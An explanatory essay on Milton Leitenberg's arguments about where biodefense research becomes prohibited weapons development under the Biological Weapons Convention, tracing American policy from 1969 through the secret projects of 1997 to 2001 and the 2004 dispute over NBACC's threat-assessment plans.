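# Milton Leitenberg on the line between defensive and offensive biological research

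## The ban on biological weapons and its exception for defense, 1969 to 1989

Milton Leitenberg, an arms-control scholar at the University of Maryland, has argued that some American biodefense projects came to resemble the weapons work they were meant to guard against. Biodefense is work to protect people, animals and crops from biological weapons, for example with vaccines, detectors and protective equipment. Leitenberg had some laboratory experience and was already writing on the subject in 1970, at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

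Leitenberg's central question is when studying a weapon in order to defend against it becomes making one. The answer isn't obvious from the biology, because the early steps are largely the same. To develop either a vaccine or a weapon, a laboratory has to grow the microbe and find out how it causes disease. The United States has had to answer the question in practice since 1969, when it gave up its biological weapons but kept its research on defending against them.

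### The American decision of 1969

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, ending a program that dated from the Second World War. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce, according to the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, later explained the reasoning in testimony printed in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Global Spread of Chemical and Biological Weapons* (1990). He said that biological weapons could threaten large populations as gravely as nuclear weapons and cost much less, so their spread would leave Americans hostage to many more countries. He added that the American program was "pioneering an easily duplicated technology" and would probably inspire imitators. This argument implies that a country can endanger itself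 by being the first to work out how to make a weapon, whatever its intentions. Leitenberg and other critics later applied the same argument to biodefense.

The administration said publicly that it would keep only research for defensive purposes, "strictly defined". A critical report on the Army's biodefense program, which The Christian Science Monitor circulated by fax in 1993, contrasted that phrase with the top-secret directive that put the decision into effect, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, signed the directive, which limited the American program to research and development for defense, such as immunization and safety measures. It added that this "does not preclude research into those offensive aspects" of biological agents that officials had to understand to plan defenses. It gave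 no test for deciding which offensive research was necessary for defense.

The interagency study behind the decision had dealt with the point more openly. Leitenberg quotes its key paragraph in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* (2004). The officials who wrote it agreed that even a purely defensive program "would require some offensive R&D". But they thought a defensive program would emphasize basic and exploratory research on all aspects of biological warfare, along with warning devices and medical treatment, while an offensive one would emphasize mass production, turning agents into weapons, and standardizing both. This is a difference of emphasis that comes late in the process, so almost any research could count as defensive as long as nobody went on to build an arsenal.

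Leitenberg wrote that, for the United States, Kissinger's memorandum "cut away the problem" of sorting research into defensive and offensive, since it permitted both. But in January 2002 the Defense Department told the public that the government had "ceased all offensive biological research in November 1969", although the memorandum had not committed the government to doing so.

In September 1970, less than a year after the ban, the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in the *Washington Post* that the Army was moving scientists from its old weapons program to Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The Army's first list of proposed defensive work included producing virulent strains of new agents and then developing defenses against them. One official said this sounded very much like what the Army had been doing before. Others told Hersh that the White House had given way to the Pentagon over what counted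 as defensive research.

### Article I and the missing word

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in March 1975. In Article I, the central ban, each member undertakes never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" two classes of things.

The first paragraph covers microbes, other biological agents and toxins if a member cannot justify the type or the amount it holds by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It bans no agent by name, so the same culture can be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in a munitions plant, and the rule covers agents that nobody had thought of in 1972. Tucker pointed out in *Biological Threat Assessment* (2004) that this flexibility has a drawback, because the text does not specify which types and quantities a government may keep to study threats and test defenses.

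The second paragraph covers weapons, equipment and delivery devices designed to use those agents "for hostile purposes" or in war. It has no exception for protective or peaceful purposes. After a CIA contractor reconstructed a Soviet bomblet in the late 1990s, a legal dispute arose over whether a government may still build a delivery device to study it.

Neither paragraph contains the word "research". In a working paper of August 1968, the British government proposed banning research aimed at producing the forbidden agents and equipment, and its draft treaty of July 1969 kept that ban. American and Soviet diplomats left it out of the version that states eventually accepted.

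The British clause would not have settled Leitenberg's question, because "aimed at production" also describes a purpose. As a more practical check, the 1968 paper called for civil health authorities to have access to any research that might give rise to suspicion, and for the work to be open to international investigation if required. The loss of that access probably mattered more than the change in wording.

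The omission also made the meaning of "develop" very important. If research is allowed and development is banned, a government needs to know where research ends and development begins, and Leitenberg found no definition of that boundary that diplomats had agreed on internationally. The US National Science Foundation defines development as the use of research knowledge to produce useful materials, devices and methods, including prototypes. The Pentagon has its own categories for purchasing. Leitenberg found it hard to imagine states adapting either for a treaty.

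### "Vulnerability studies" and playing the attacker

The BWC gave its members until 26 December 1975 to destroy their biological weapons or convert them to peaceful use. As the date approached, American officials needed a working definition of peaceful purposes. Ingersoll, the deputy secretary of state, wrote in *United States Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention* (1975), a State Department memorandum to the White House, that the purposes Article I allowed were "not spelled out by the Convention". He proposed a list of permitted activities on which the agencies had agreed, and left the right type and quantity of agent for each project to be judged case by case. Brent Scowcroft, President Gerald Ford's national security adviser, recommended in his covering memorandum, also titled *United States Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention*, that the heads of agencies certify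 their compliance, and Ford approved.

The resulting Scowcroft memorandum went out on 23 December. It allowed agencies to keep biological agents for seven kinds of activity only:

- preventing, diagnosing and treating disease;
- protecting people, animals, plants and materials from exposure;
- detecting other parties' work on such agents;
- research to increase knowledge, if "not intended for weapons development";
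- agriculture and the environment;
- industrial processes;
- teaching related to any of these.

The entry on protection covered masks, filters, detectors and decontamination, and it also included "vulnerability studies", a term the memorandum did not define.

Much of the later argument is about what those two words allowed. Tucker read them narrowly, as authorizing studies of vulnerability but not the creation of new pathogens or new ways of making them into weapons. *Preventing the Hostile Use of Biotechnology* (2002), an editorial in a journal on chemical and biological arms control, likewise held that parts of the later secret program went "well beyond" Ford's limits. The narrow reading fits the rest of the list, which includes gas masks and air filters. But the list sets out purposes, with little about methods, so an official could reply that studying a vulnerability sometimes requires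 the pathogen or weapon itself. "Vulnerability testing" had also been a term in the offensive program. According to a text from a 1977 Senate hearing that Leitenberg quotes, it meant finding out which agents an enemy would probably use, how he would release them and how much damage would follow.

This kind of work is now usually called threat assessment. It means studying what an attacker could do, sometimes by making or testing part of the weapon, in order to plan defenses. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes it as typically classified work that explores the offensive side of agents and delivery mechanisms for defensive purposes. Red-teaming, a related term, means playing the attacker to find weaknesses. The term comes from the Cold War, when red stood for the Soviet side. Tucker wrote that red-teaming in biodefense can mean writing scenarios, modeling an attack on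 a computer, or developing and testing new pathogens in a laboratory.

Those activities carry very different risks. Enemark's *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* (2006) gives a low-risk example, in which scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the release of smallpox in a city. Their results helped to focus a debate over whether to vaccinate everyone or only those at special risk. The simulation broke no treaty, although one of the scientists admitted that in the wrong hands it would be "a terrorist recipe". In the riskiest work, the defender makes the dangerous object itself. Supporters compare this to testing a bulletproof vest, which requires a bullet. Leitenberg answered that bullets already exist and nobody has prohibited them.

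### Declarations in place of inspection

The BWC created no inspectorate. At review conferences in 1986 and 1991, its members agreed to send one another yearly confidence-building declarations about their biodefense programs and facilities. These were meant to let a government at least show that it had nothing to hide, even if outsiders could not tell defensive work from offensive work by looking at it. The CBW Conventions Bulletin (2001) observed that the location and general nature of biodefense work would reassure other states if a government declared them routinely, but would do harm if they leaked.

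The declarations have an obvious weakness, since the state under suspicion writes them. The form for national biodefense programs also covers only facilities that devote "a substantial proportion" of their resources to such work, so a government has some room to leave out a laboratory where biodefense is a sideline. Members were still trying to improve on this in 2022, when they set up a working group to consider compliance and verification, among other measures (Dando and Whitby 2024).

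Accounts differ on how open the American program was in these years. Tucker thought it "reasonably open" for two decades after ratification, with unclassified threat assessments and detailed annual reports to Congress. But according to a report that The Christian Science Monitor circulated, the Army's program obscured much of its work and had fought a 1989 proposal in Congress to make it publish a full list of its research.

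### The problem of intent

Leitenberg had considered the problem before there was a treaty, in a 1970 study for SIPRI that he prepared as a background paper for an international congress of microbiologists in Mexico City. He asked whether any characteristics of a piece of research could show it to be military or civilian, offensive or defensive. He concluded that such distinctions were perhaps possible, but that an observer's judgment of a project depended largely on what the observer knew or suspected about the national program around it. He called this the "intent" of the program.

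More than thirty years later he wrote that the circular nature of this conclusion "significantly undercut its value". Suppose an inspector finds a foreign laboratory working to make a microbe more virulent. To decide whether the work is defensive, the inspector has to know what the national program is for. But that is what the inspector came to find out, and the laboratory's projects are among the main evidence for it. Whether a person sees vaccine testing or a weapon therefore depends on whether they already trust the government.

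The view that intent separates permitted from forbidden research spread nonetheless. William Beisel, a former director of research at Fort Detrick, the center of the former American biological weapons program, said in 1984 that "It all comes down to intent", and witnesses at a congressional hearing in 1988 agreed that the researcher's intention was the main difference. Leitenberg doubted that any government, least of all the United States, would accept a claim of defensive intent from a country it suspected. He asked on what basis the United States judged other countries' programs to be offensive. Research could hardly be the basis, since American rules allowed it, and by the time he wrote, the United States had also defended some development and testing and the production of small quantities as legitimate biodefense. He wrote that none of these questions had "ever been answered".

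A case from the period shows how little the research alone can prove. In 1988 the journalist Charles Piller and the molecular biologist Keith Yamamoto published a review of 329 biotechnology projects that the Pentagon had funded between 1980 and 1986. They picked out the 86 that seemed most offensive, and judged that 51 of these could lead to new biological weapons agents and 23 to agents that defeat vaccines. Leitenberg repeatedly asked them how they had decided, but never got a detailed account. A manager of the program could have replied that a country must know whether its own vaccines hold. The figures may reflect the reviewers' suspicions as much as the projects themselves.

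Iraq is the more instructive case because United Nations inspectors eventually forced it to admit that it had an offensive program. After the Gulf War of 1991, the inspectors found Iraqi studies of dangerous agents. The report circulated by fax in 1993 argued that, apart from the perception of offensive intent, this research did not differ in form from work the American biodefense program had long done. Anyone comparing only the research would therefore have had to reach the same verdict on both countries.

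### Huxsoll's line

American spending on biodefense rose steeply in the 1980s, and Congress began to ask what the money was for. When the Army sought funds in 1984 for a high-containment test facility at Dugway, Senator James Sasser worried that it could be used to test and produce offensive weapons. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger answered that protective systems had to be tested against "known or suspected Soviet agents" to make sure they worked. In 1987 an Army Science Board panel considered whether the Army was engaged in offensive biological activities. In its report, the panel analyzed public attitudes on the matter and how to improve them, but on the question itself it said only that members who had received classified briefings could perhaps answer.

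Colonel David Huxsoll, commander of the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, the Army's main laboratory for medical biodefense, gave a more substantial reply on 17 May 1989. He gave the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs a chart titled "Defensive or Offensive Research?" and explained where the two differ. He conceded that in basic research the laboratory techniques would be "very similar", though the objectives differed, but said the work diverged after that. A team making a vaccine would try to weaken or kill the agent and would have to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration. A team making a weapon would try to increase the agent's virulence or toxicity and produce far more of it than any vaccine required. It would also have to keep the agent stable, spread it and deliver it to a target. These last activities, Huxsoll said, were "clearly prohibited" by the BWC.

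Huxsoll's chart was a better test than intent because it listed things that an outsider might hope to observe. It was also stricter than the 1969 memorandum, under which an official could justify almost any of the forbidden activities as research that defense required. Leitenberg saw the chart as a picture of the 1969 interagency paragraph, but the two differ slightly. The paragraph had allowed defensive research to cover "all aspects" of biological warfare, and Huxsoll classed several of them as offensive.

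His scheme had difficulties. When committee staff questioned him, he appeared to fall back on intent and the presence of maximum-containment laboratories to judge a program's purpose. Vaccine work is also hard to separate from offensive work. According to a 1949 military study cited in the report that The Christian Science Monitor circulated, an attacker must first be able to immunize his own troops, and most of what defensive research taught was "applicable to offensive problems as well".

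Huxsoll's testimony bound no agency, and the treaty did not contain the line he drew. But Leitenberg stressed that the Defense Department had to clear a statement of this kind before an officer could give it to the Senate. In 1989, then, the Pentagon was willing to have a senior officer testify that work to make an agent more virulent, more stable or easier to spread was forbidden. Enemark wrote in 2006 that several American agencies, most prominently a new federal laboratory at Fort Detrick, were doing or planning research in exactly those areas.

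## Three secret American projects and Leitenberg's study of the problem, 1997 to 2004

Eight years after Huxsoll told the Senate that the BWC prohibited work on spreading and delivering a biological agent, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) set out to build and test a biological bomblet. The public learned of this on 4 September 2001, when the *New York Times* published *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), which described the bomblet and two other secret projects. The others were a small plant for producing germs and a plan to make a more dangerous form of anthrax. In each case the sponsoring agency said it wanted to understand what an enemy could do.

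### What the agencies built

The CIA's project, Clear Vision, began in 1997 under Gene Johnson, a senior agency scientist. Intelligence officials had reports that at least one country was trying to buy a Soviet-designed bomblet, a miniature bomb that releases germs as a mist, and Johnson wanted to know how much damage it could do. The agency first asked its spies to find or buy one. When they failed, it had the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor in Ohio, build a replica. Battelle filled the replica with simulants, harmless stand-ins for dangerous agents, and measured how it performed in different atmospheric conditions. Officials stressed that the replica lacked a fuse and other parts that a working bomb needs. Leitenberg (2005) writes in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* that the project apparently produced more than one bomblet, for different tests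 at different sites.

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, ran Project Bacchus in 1999 and 2000 to find out whether a terrorist or a hostile state could set up a biological weapons plant without anyone noticing. A team bought commercial equipment, assembled a plant in the Nevada desert and made two pounds of simulant, according to Enemark. The agency looked for signs that an outsider might have noticed while the team was buying equipment, building the plant or producing the simulant. The three journalists reported in their book *Germs*, published soon afterwards, that the project's sponsors thought "a nation or bioterrorist" could do the same undetected. Leitenberg accepted this conclusion only for nations. Because the people who built the plant were professionals, he thought their success showed what a small national program could do but very little about what terrorists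 could do.

Project Jefferson belonged to the Defense Intelligence Agency. In 1995 Russian scientists disclosed that they had genetically altered the anthrax bacterium, and in 1997 they published results in which the altered form overcame Russia's anthrax vaccine in hamsters. The Pentagon had just decided to give its soldiers a different vaccine and wanted to know whether it would protect them against the altered form. American officials asked Russia for a sample, which Russia repeatedly promised but never sent, so the agency planned to have Battelle make a gram or less of the altered bacterium. This was still a plan when the *Times* story appeared.

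### Who reviewed the work

Clear Vision received the most scrutiny. The CIA's lawyers approved it at the start because they judged its intent to be defensive. In late 1999 George Tenet, the director of the CIA, set up an advisory group on the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and the agency briefed the group on Clear Vision. The group included Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate who had advised the government on biological weapons for four decades.

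According to Leitenberg, Lederberg warned that the project raised questions of compliance with the BWC, and that if it became public, observers would ask whether the United States was engaged in offensive work. Lederberg therefore thought that Tenet could not authorize it alone and would have to send it to the president's office for review by several agencies. Another member of the group added that American intelligence would treat the same project in another country as evidence, on its face, of an offensive weapons program. This remark is the most damaging of the three because it means that American officials were relying on a defense they would have rejected from any other country, though it does not prove that Clear Vision was offensive.

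The National Security Council approved the project over the objection of the State Department's legal adviser. Miller and colleagues give a different order of events, in which a White House lawyer led an assessment by several departments, which found no violation, and the project went ahead. The argument resumed after the tests had ended in 2000, and it was only then that a State Department official maintained that the ban on weapons covered even a partial model. "A bomb is a bomb is a bomb," another official said. This time the departments did not agree, and the CIA ended the project while still insisting that it had the right to continue. In both accounts, the CIA began Clear Vision before anyone outside the agency ruled on its legality.

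The other two projects had less outside review. The Pentagon never told the White House about the Nevada plant. The CIA had drawn up the first plan to reproduce the Russian anthrax but hesitated because it had no specific report that an adversary was trying to turn the altered bacterium into a weapon. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* reports that the Army's main medical biodefense laboratory had also decided against repeating the Russian work because it might infringe the BWC. Pentagon lawyers then reviewed the proposal and found that it complied. The Defense Department gave final approval in mid-October 2001, six weeks after the disclosure.

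The United States mentioned none of the three projects in its yearly declarations to other BWC members. Leitenberg thought the rules for the declarations required it to include them, and he later listed a fourth undeclared project, Bite Size. Tucker wrote that the Bush administration, in justifying the omissions, seemed to imply that the declarations covered only the Defense Department. That would not have excused leaving out Bacchus and Jefferson, which were Defense Department projects. In November 2000, British and American military officials met in London, mostly to discuss non-lethal chemical weapons. The report of the meeting similarly stated that treaties including the BWC did not apply to the Departments of Justice and Energy, and it recommended agreements with those departments to pursue technologies that were off limits to the Pentagon. Leitenberg called the claimed exemption "ludicrous",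 since a treaty binds the whole government.

In the summer of 2001, President George W. Bush rejected a draft agreement that would have added declarations and site visits to the BWC. Officials told the *Times* that a significant reason was the need to keep such projects secret. The agreement would probably have opened Battelle's laboratory to inspectors.

Most of what the public knows about the three projects comes from the same three reporters, as Enemark warned readers before analyzing the projects. Official statements confirm the outline. *U.S Meeting Biological treaty Obligations, Defense Says* (International Information Programs, 2001) summarizes a briefing in which Victoria Clarke, the Pentagon's spokeswoman, acknowledged the anthrax study on the day the story appeared. RFE/RL (2001) reported that the White House spokesman, Ari Fleischer, had acknowledged the secret research and said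 it fully complied with international agreements. A CIA spokesman conceded "laboratory or experimental" work and said that the agency had briefed the relevant congressional committees. But these statements add little about what the agencies built and give outsiders no way to check the legal reasoning.

Brugger noted in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* that few other governments responded. The attacks of 11 September soon took over the news. But one European official complained privately that the projects would make it "much easier for others" to pass off their own work as legitimate biodefense. In July 2002 the head of an Indian military research organization announced that India had tested some biological and chemical agents to develop safeguards, and said that "no convention stops us from doing that".

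### The projects and Article I

Enemark tested each project against the wording of Article I and found Clear Vision the hardest to defend. He thought it critical that the article's second paragraph bans devices "designed", rather than "intended", for hostile use. Someone may intend to stir paint with a rifle, he wrote, but the rifle is still designed to fire bullets. A copy of a Soviet bomblet is likewise designed to spread disease, even if its owner only wants to measure how well it works, so on this reading a government could not lawfully keep one in a museum.

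James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, explained that the second paragraph has no exception for defense because the negotiators never meant to legitimize developing delivery devices for defensive purposes. If they had, any country could have built all the components of a weapon and called the work protective. The treaty's preamble supports his account, since it states the aim of excluding "completely" the possibility of anyone using biological agents as weapons.

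The CIA had a partial defense. The second paragraph includes the words "for hostile purposes", and a lawyer could argue that Battelle designed its model for a laboratory. The agency could also say that it had built no weapon, because the model lacked a fuse. The strict reading is still better, because the exception for protective purposes appears only in the first paragraph, and if incomplete devices were lawful, a country could store any number of bomblets that each lacked one part. But Leonard was not always so strict. In September 2001 he told Miller and colleagues that research on munitions could be justified, depending on the specifics, and that the secret work as they described it was "foolish, but not illegal".

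Enemark thought American law might well have led officials to believe that Clear Vision was legitimate, although in his view the project still exceeded the limits of the treaty. The statute that makes biological weapons a crime, in force since 1990, bans agents, toxins and delivery systems "for use as a weapon", but excludes from that phrase anything held for protective or other peaceful purposes. Because the exclusion covers delivery systems as well as microbes, Congress had written into domestic law the exception that Leonard said the negotiators had refused.

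The legality of Bacchus is harder to judge. The project used harmless microbes in a small quantity, so the first paragraph of Article I poses little obstacle. Enemark suggested that the plant might still count as equipment designed to use biological agents for hostile purposes, and called its legality "at best questionable". That argument is weaker than it is for the bomblet, because a plant assembled from ordinary commercial parts makes an agent but does not deliver it. The American Prospect's *Sidebar to "The Invisible Enemy"* classed both Pentagon projects as permissible defensive research, but reported that many experts thought the secret experiments had violated at least the spirit of the treaty.

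Enemark considered Jefferson the easiest to justify. In his view, the project would copy a known threat to develop protection against it. The Russians had already made the altered bacterium and published their results, so the Americans would not be inventing a danger. A critic could say that anthrax able to defeat a vaccine is a type of agent with no peaceful use in any quantity, but Enemark thought his own description was fairer. Yet the Army's own laboratory had turned the project down on treaty grounds, and Enemark conceded that some doubt must remain about any military effort to make anthrax resistant to the most likely defense against it.

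### Why single experiments prove so little

Leitenberg took up the wider problem in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, the long final part of a book he published in 2004. He called his method "somewhat unorthodox". He collected cases from several countries and asked whether an observer could have told, from the research alone, what kind of program it served.

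In one case, in June 2001, a campaign group called the Sunshine Project charged that the German armed forces' medical laboratories had crossed from defensive into offensive work. Its main evidence was a strain of the bacterium that causes tularemia, a disease that several countries had studied as a weapon. The strain carried genes for resistance to antibiotics, and the group concluded that German scientists had inserted them. Leitenberg found that the strain had come from a Swedish defense laboratory with the genes already in it. Swedish researchers had used them as markers, a routine way to pick out the bacteria in which an experiment has worked, and the antibiotics concerned were not the ones doctors prefer for tularemia. The group later accepted that an aggressive intention could "surely be excluded", though it still wanted the army to destroy the bacteria.

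The history of the strain and the reason for the markers cleared the German laboratory. An inspector who examined only the bacterium would have found resistance genes in a potential weapons agent, as the Sunshine Project did.

A Soviet case shows the opposite risk, that weapons work can be presented as defensive. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the Soviet biological weapons program, accused scientists at a Siberian institute of combining two viruses as a step toward a weapon. The institute admitted the experiment but said it was seeking a better vaccine. This was plausible, since American Army scientists used very similar methods to develop vaccines, and one of them had described his work to an audience that included people from the same institute. Alibek replied that the vaccine was a cover story, and that he knew this because he had helped run the program. Leitenberg thought that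 such a weapons project had almost certainly existed, but that nobody could settle the dispute from the two claims alone.

He found the same techniques in civilian medical research on cancer, AIDS and multiple sclerosis. He concluded that it was "essentially impossible" to classify such experiments in isolation.

### What whole programs reveal

Leitenberg also compared several American activities, taken together, with Huxsoll's 1989 chart: the three secret projects, several large chambers for testing how agents spread through air, new research plans at the Departments of Defense and Energy, and the small amounts of dried anthrax that the Army had kept making since 1969. The United States had not declared the chambers either. He called this collection "much more informative and suggestive" than the single experiments, because several items fell on the side of the chart Huxsoll had labeled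 prohibited.

Leitenberg also included Piller and Yamamoto's review from the 1980s, which picked out 86 of 329 Pentagon projects as the most "offensive". This is the weakest item in the collection, because the reviewers never made their criteria clear. Leitenberg said that their figures could show how dual-purpose research is, how easily a weapons program could pass as defense, or what people conclude once they suspect a program's intent. Their breakdown also gives less cause for alarm than the total. Only five of the 86 projects had a possible application to spreading agents through the air, and three to making agents resistant to drugs. The largest group might lead to new agents, as might a great deal of microbiology.

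American intelligence agencies had tried to make such judgments more systematic. In 1993 the Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center compared about forty features of a weapons facility with those of a legitimate one, such as who paid for it, how heavily it was guarded and whether it sold any product. Leitenberg thought the comparison quite reasonable as a whole but saw that any single feature could mislead. For example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, also keeps foreign microbes under high security.

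Leitenberg doubted that officials applied such tests evenly. In May 2002 John Bolton, an under secretary of state, said that Cuba had "at least a limited offensive biological warfare research and development effort", but offered no evidence. Other officials told the *New York Times* that Cuba had been experimenting with anthrax. Leitenberg pointed out that the United States had experimented with anthrax continuously since 1969, and asked what made the Cuban work different. When Bolton repeated the charge in 2004, he conceded that the intelligence behind it was "problematic".

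The Iraqi plant at Al-Hakam is Leitenberg's best evidence of what a sound judgment requires. Iraq told the United Nations that the plant made protein for animal feed. It stood in the desert 60 kilometers south of Baghdad, on a three-by-six-kilometer site with guard towers, a high fence and underground cold stores. Inspectors from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) first went there in September 1991. One was fairly sure it was a weapons plant, but colleagues who saw the same buildings disagreed. Another mission in the spring of 1994 found that Iraq's explanations for some equipment matched neither what the inspectors saw nor their calculations, but the mission's leaders still had doubts. A panel of outside consultants sided with the analysts who suspected weapons work, and UNSCOM's headquarters remained divided through the autumn.

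The inspectors built their case from many small inconsistencies, including Iraq's persistent lying about the site, rather than from a single discovery. Richard Spertzel, UNSCOM's chief biological inspector and later one of Leitenberg's co-authors, said that the evidence was "fragmentary but collectively could not be explained except by a weapons program". He added that if UNSCOM had insisted on a single piece of conclusive evidence, it might never have forced Iraq to admit what it had done.

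Al-Hakam supports Leitenberg's view that more can be learned from a whole program than from single experiments, but it also shows how much work it takes to judge a program. UNSCOM had powers that no inspector has under the BWC, and Iraq had lost a war. Security Council resolutions even barred Iraq from defensive military research on biology unless UNSCOM approved it first. The inspectors still took years to agree about one large plant. A foreign government trying to judge the American program in 2001 had only the yearly declarations and a newspaper story.

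### Where to draw the line

A program is clearly offensive if it has bombs filled with a biological agent or a dedicated plant that can produce the agent by the ton. One specialist suggested to Leitenberg that 50 or 100 pounds of agent would be enough to show this. The difficult cases fall between basic research and production, where the BWC bans development without defining it.

Leitenberg found it plausible to draw the line at the "marriage of an agent with a munition or a dispersal device". Work would become prohibited development once a laboratory joined the two, and he presumed that this included weapon tests with a simulant. By this standard, Clear Vision was prohibited, but Jefferson was not because it involved no device. Bacchus would also have been lawful as long as the team only produced its simulant. Enemark reached similar results from the treaty text, while Leitenberg worked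 from the history of weapons programs. Like Huxsoll's chart, Leitenberg's line relies on something an inspector could see.

Such a rule would not be easy to apply, however. The Defense Department says it may need live agents to test alarms, protective clothing and decontamination, and a detector of airborne germs is hard to test without releasing germs or a simulant into the air. In 2002 an Army research center was looking for a contractor to develop and operate devices for spreading powders, liquids and microbes. A workable rule would have to distinguish a laboratory sprayer from a weapon, perhaps based on whether the device copies something a soldier or terrorist would use.

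### Openness and the intelligence agencies

With no agreed line between defensive and offensive research, Leitenberg put much of his hope in openness. People with long experience of the British, American, Swedish and Russian biodefense programs told him that the key was being able to show any foreign visitor a site and explain the work there. Leonard similarly told the *Times* in 2001 that disclosure was important evidence of a "clean heart". But many national security officials had opposed the draft inspection agreement because they feared it would reveal the country's worst vulnerabilities to adversaries.

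Leitenberg's position allows for much of that fear. In the same chapter he was appalled that the government had declassified technical reports from its old weapons program and sold them cheaply to anyone who asked. He wrote that it should never have released them. The openness he wanted therefore concerned where the work was done, who paid for it and what it was for. Tucker proposed a version of this in which the United States would list every biodefense project in its declarations, including classified ones, but leave out the sensitive details. Under that rule, the government could have told other countries that Clear Vision existed without publishing the bomblet's design. It would then have had to defend the project in public, which may be the main reason it would have resisted the rule.

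Leitenberg's firmest recommendation in the chapter was that intelligence agencies should have nothing to do with biodefense programs. He based this partly on the historical record. The Soviet and Iraqi offensive programs both began under the control of intelligence agencies. In 1975, investigators discovered that the CIA had kept a collection of microbes and toxins for itself after Nixon ordered the government to destroy its stocks. Leitenberg also argued that the CIA had no need to do this research itself, since at least ten other agencies and laboratories worked on biodefense and could tell it whatever it needed to know. Protecting the country might well be the CIA's job, he wrote, but that did not mean it took over the Coast Guard's tasks. Because an intelligence agency works in secret, its involvement gives other countries immediate grounds for suspicion.

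The events of 1997 to 2001 only partly bear him out. The CIA did run Clear Vision, the project with the weakest legal defense, but that project also reached outside advisers and the National Security Council. The agency behind Bacchus was not an intelligence agency, and it never told the White House what it was building. Secrecy and the lack of any central review were problems in both projects. This explanation fits better with Leitenberg's observation that the Army's medical laboratory had a policy of doing no classified research. He thought this might be why the most questionable work had gone to contractors, the Department of Energy and the CIA.

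## "Biodefense Crossing the Line" and the replies to it, 2004 to 2026

On 9 February 2004 Lieutenant Colonel George Korch of the US Army described the new National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC) to a Defense Department workshop on pest management in Jacksonville, Florida. Korch was deputy director of the center, a federal laboratory that the Department of Homeland Security was setting up at Fort Detrick, Maryland. One part of the center would do forensic work, such as tracing the source of a microbe after an attack. Another part would assess threats, and Korch summarized its tasks on a slide as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, and Disperse". The plan covered genetically engineered microbes as well as natural ones.

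Anyone could still download the slides from the workshop's online schedule in April. In May, Leitenberg, Leonard and Spertzel argued in *Biodefense crossing the line* (2004) that the plan might take the United States outside the BWC. Politics and the Life Sciences was running more than a year late, so their commentary appears in its September 2003 issue, dated five months before the briefing they discuss. The journal's editor, R. H. Sprinkle, explained in *Lines, shares, games, and bases* (2004) that he was writing in October 2004 and had already put the commentary online under its real date.

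Leitenberg's co-authors had both worked on the subject in government. Leonard had been the chief American negotiator of the BWC, and Spertzel had been deputy director of the Army's main medical biodefense laboratory before his inspections in Iraq. In 2001 Leonard had called the earlier secret projects foolish but not illegal, so his decision to co-write the commentary suggests that the new plan worried him more.

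### Four claims

Leitenberg later summarized the commentary in four points. The first was that many of the planned activities, taken together, "may constitute development in the guise of threat assessment". The BWC bans development, so this was a claim that the activities may violate the treaty. The three authors were most concerned about the sequence from storing to dispersing and about computer modeling of how an attacker might produce an agent.

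The other three points are predictions that could all come true even if the plan was lawful. At least some other governments would very likely see the plan as development. American intelligence agencies would judge a program of the same character and size in another country to be offensive. And the plan would prompt other states to start similar work.

The prediction about American intelligence matches what one of the CIA's advisers had said about Clear Vision, the agency's bomblet project. Leitenberg wrote that he and his co-authors had not known of the adviser's remark, so two groups of specialists had reached the same judgment separately. He added that people inside the administration agreed with it among themselves, but he did not name them.

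The legal claim had much less support, because the evidence was a set of slides. Leitenberg admitted this to the journalist Laurie Goodman, saying of Korch's seven verbs, "I don't know what goes into these words" (Goodman 2004, *Biodefense cost and consequence*). A laboratory might store and disperse a microbe to test a detector, which the BWC allows. He wanted to know what officials hoped to learn about stabilizing or packaging an agent, beyond what they had already learned from the old American weapons program.

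In the same interview he went further than the commentary, giving his "personal assessment" that detailed computer modeling of production methods had already crossed the line. This is hard to defend, because Article I covers agents, toxins, weapons and equipment, and a computer model is none of these. In his own book that year, Leitenberg had found it plausible that the line is crossed when an agent is joined to a munition or dispersal device. Modeling might still alarm other governments or produce results that help an attacker, but those objections are separate from whether it violates Article I.

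### What officials answered

Anthony Fauci, who directed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, told Goodman that the worries were overblown. He said the Soviet Union had made anthrax in industrial quantities and trained people to do it, while the United States trained people to make countermeasures. This fairly described his own institute's work, but the commentary had not objected to vaccines and drugs.

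Colonel Gerald Parker, who ran the threat analysis office at Homeland Security, addressed the word "modify" more directly. He promised that NBACC would not be "intentionally enhancing pathogenicity of organisms to do what-if type studies", pathogenicity being the ability to cause disease. But if validated information, secret or published, indicated that someone else had enhanced a microbe and that American defenses might fail against it, he said, the center might have to test the danger itself. He did not expect this to be a major part of the work.

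Parker's exception follows the reasoning behind Project Jefferson, the plan to copy a Russian form of anthrax, but it departs from the Army's earlier policy. *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC* (Okutani, 2007) quotes a 1989 Army statement that development of a more virulent strain was "specifically prohibited under any circumstance". Fifteen years later the prohibition had become conditional, and outsiders could not check whether officials had met the condition, since the information might be secret. Tucker thought that other countries might see even this limited work as a cover for offensive work.

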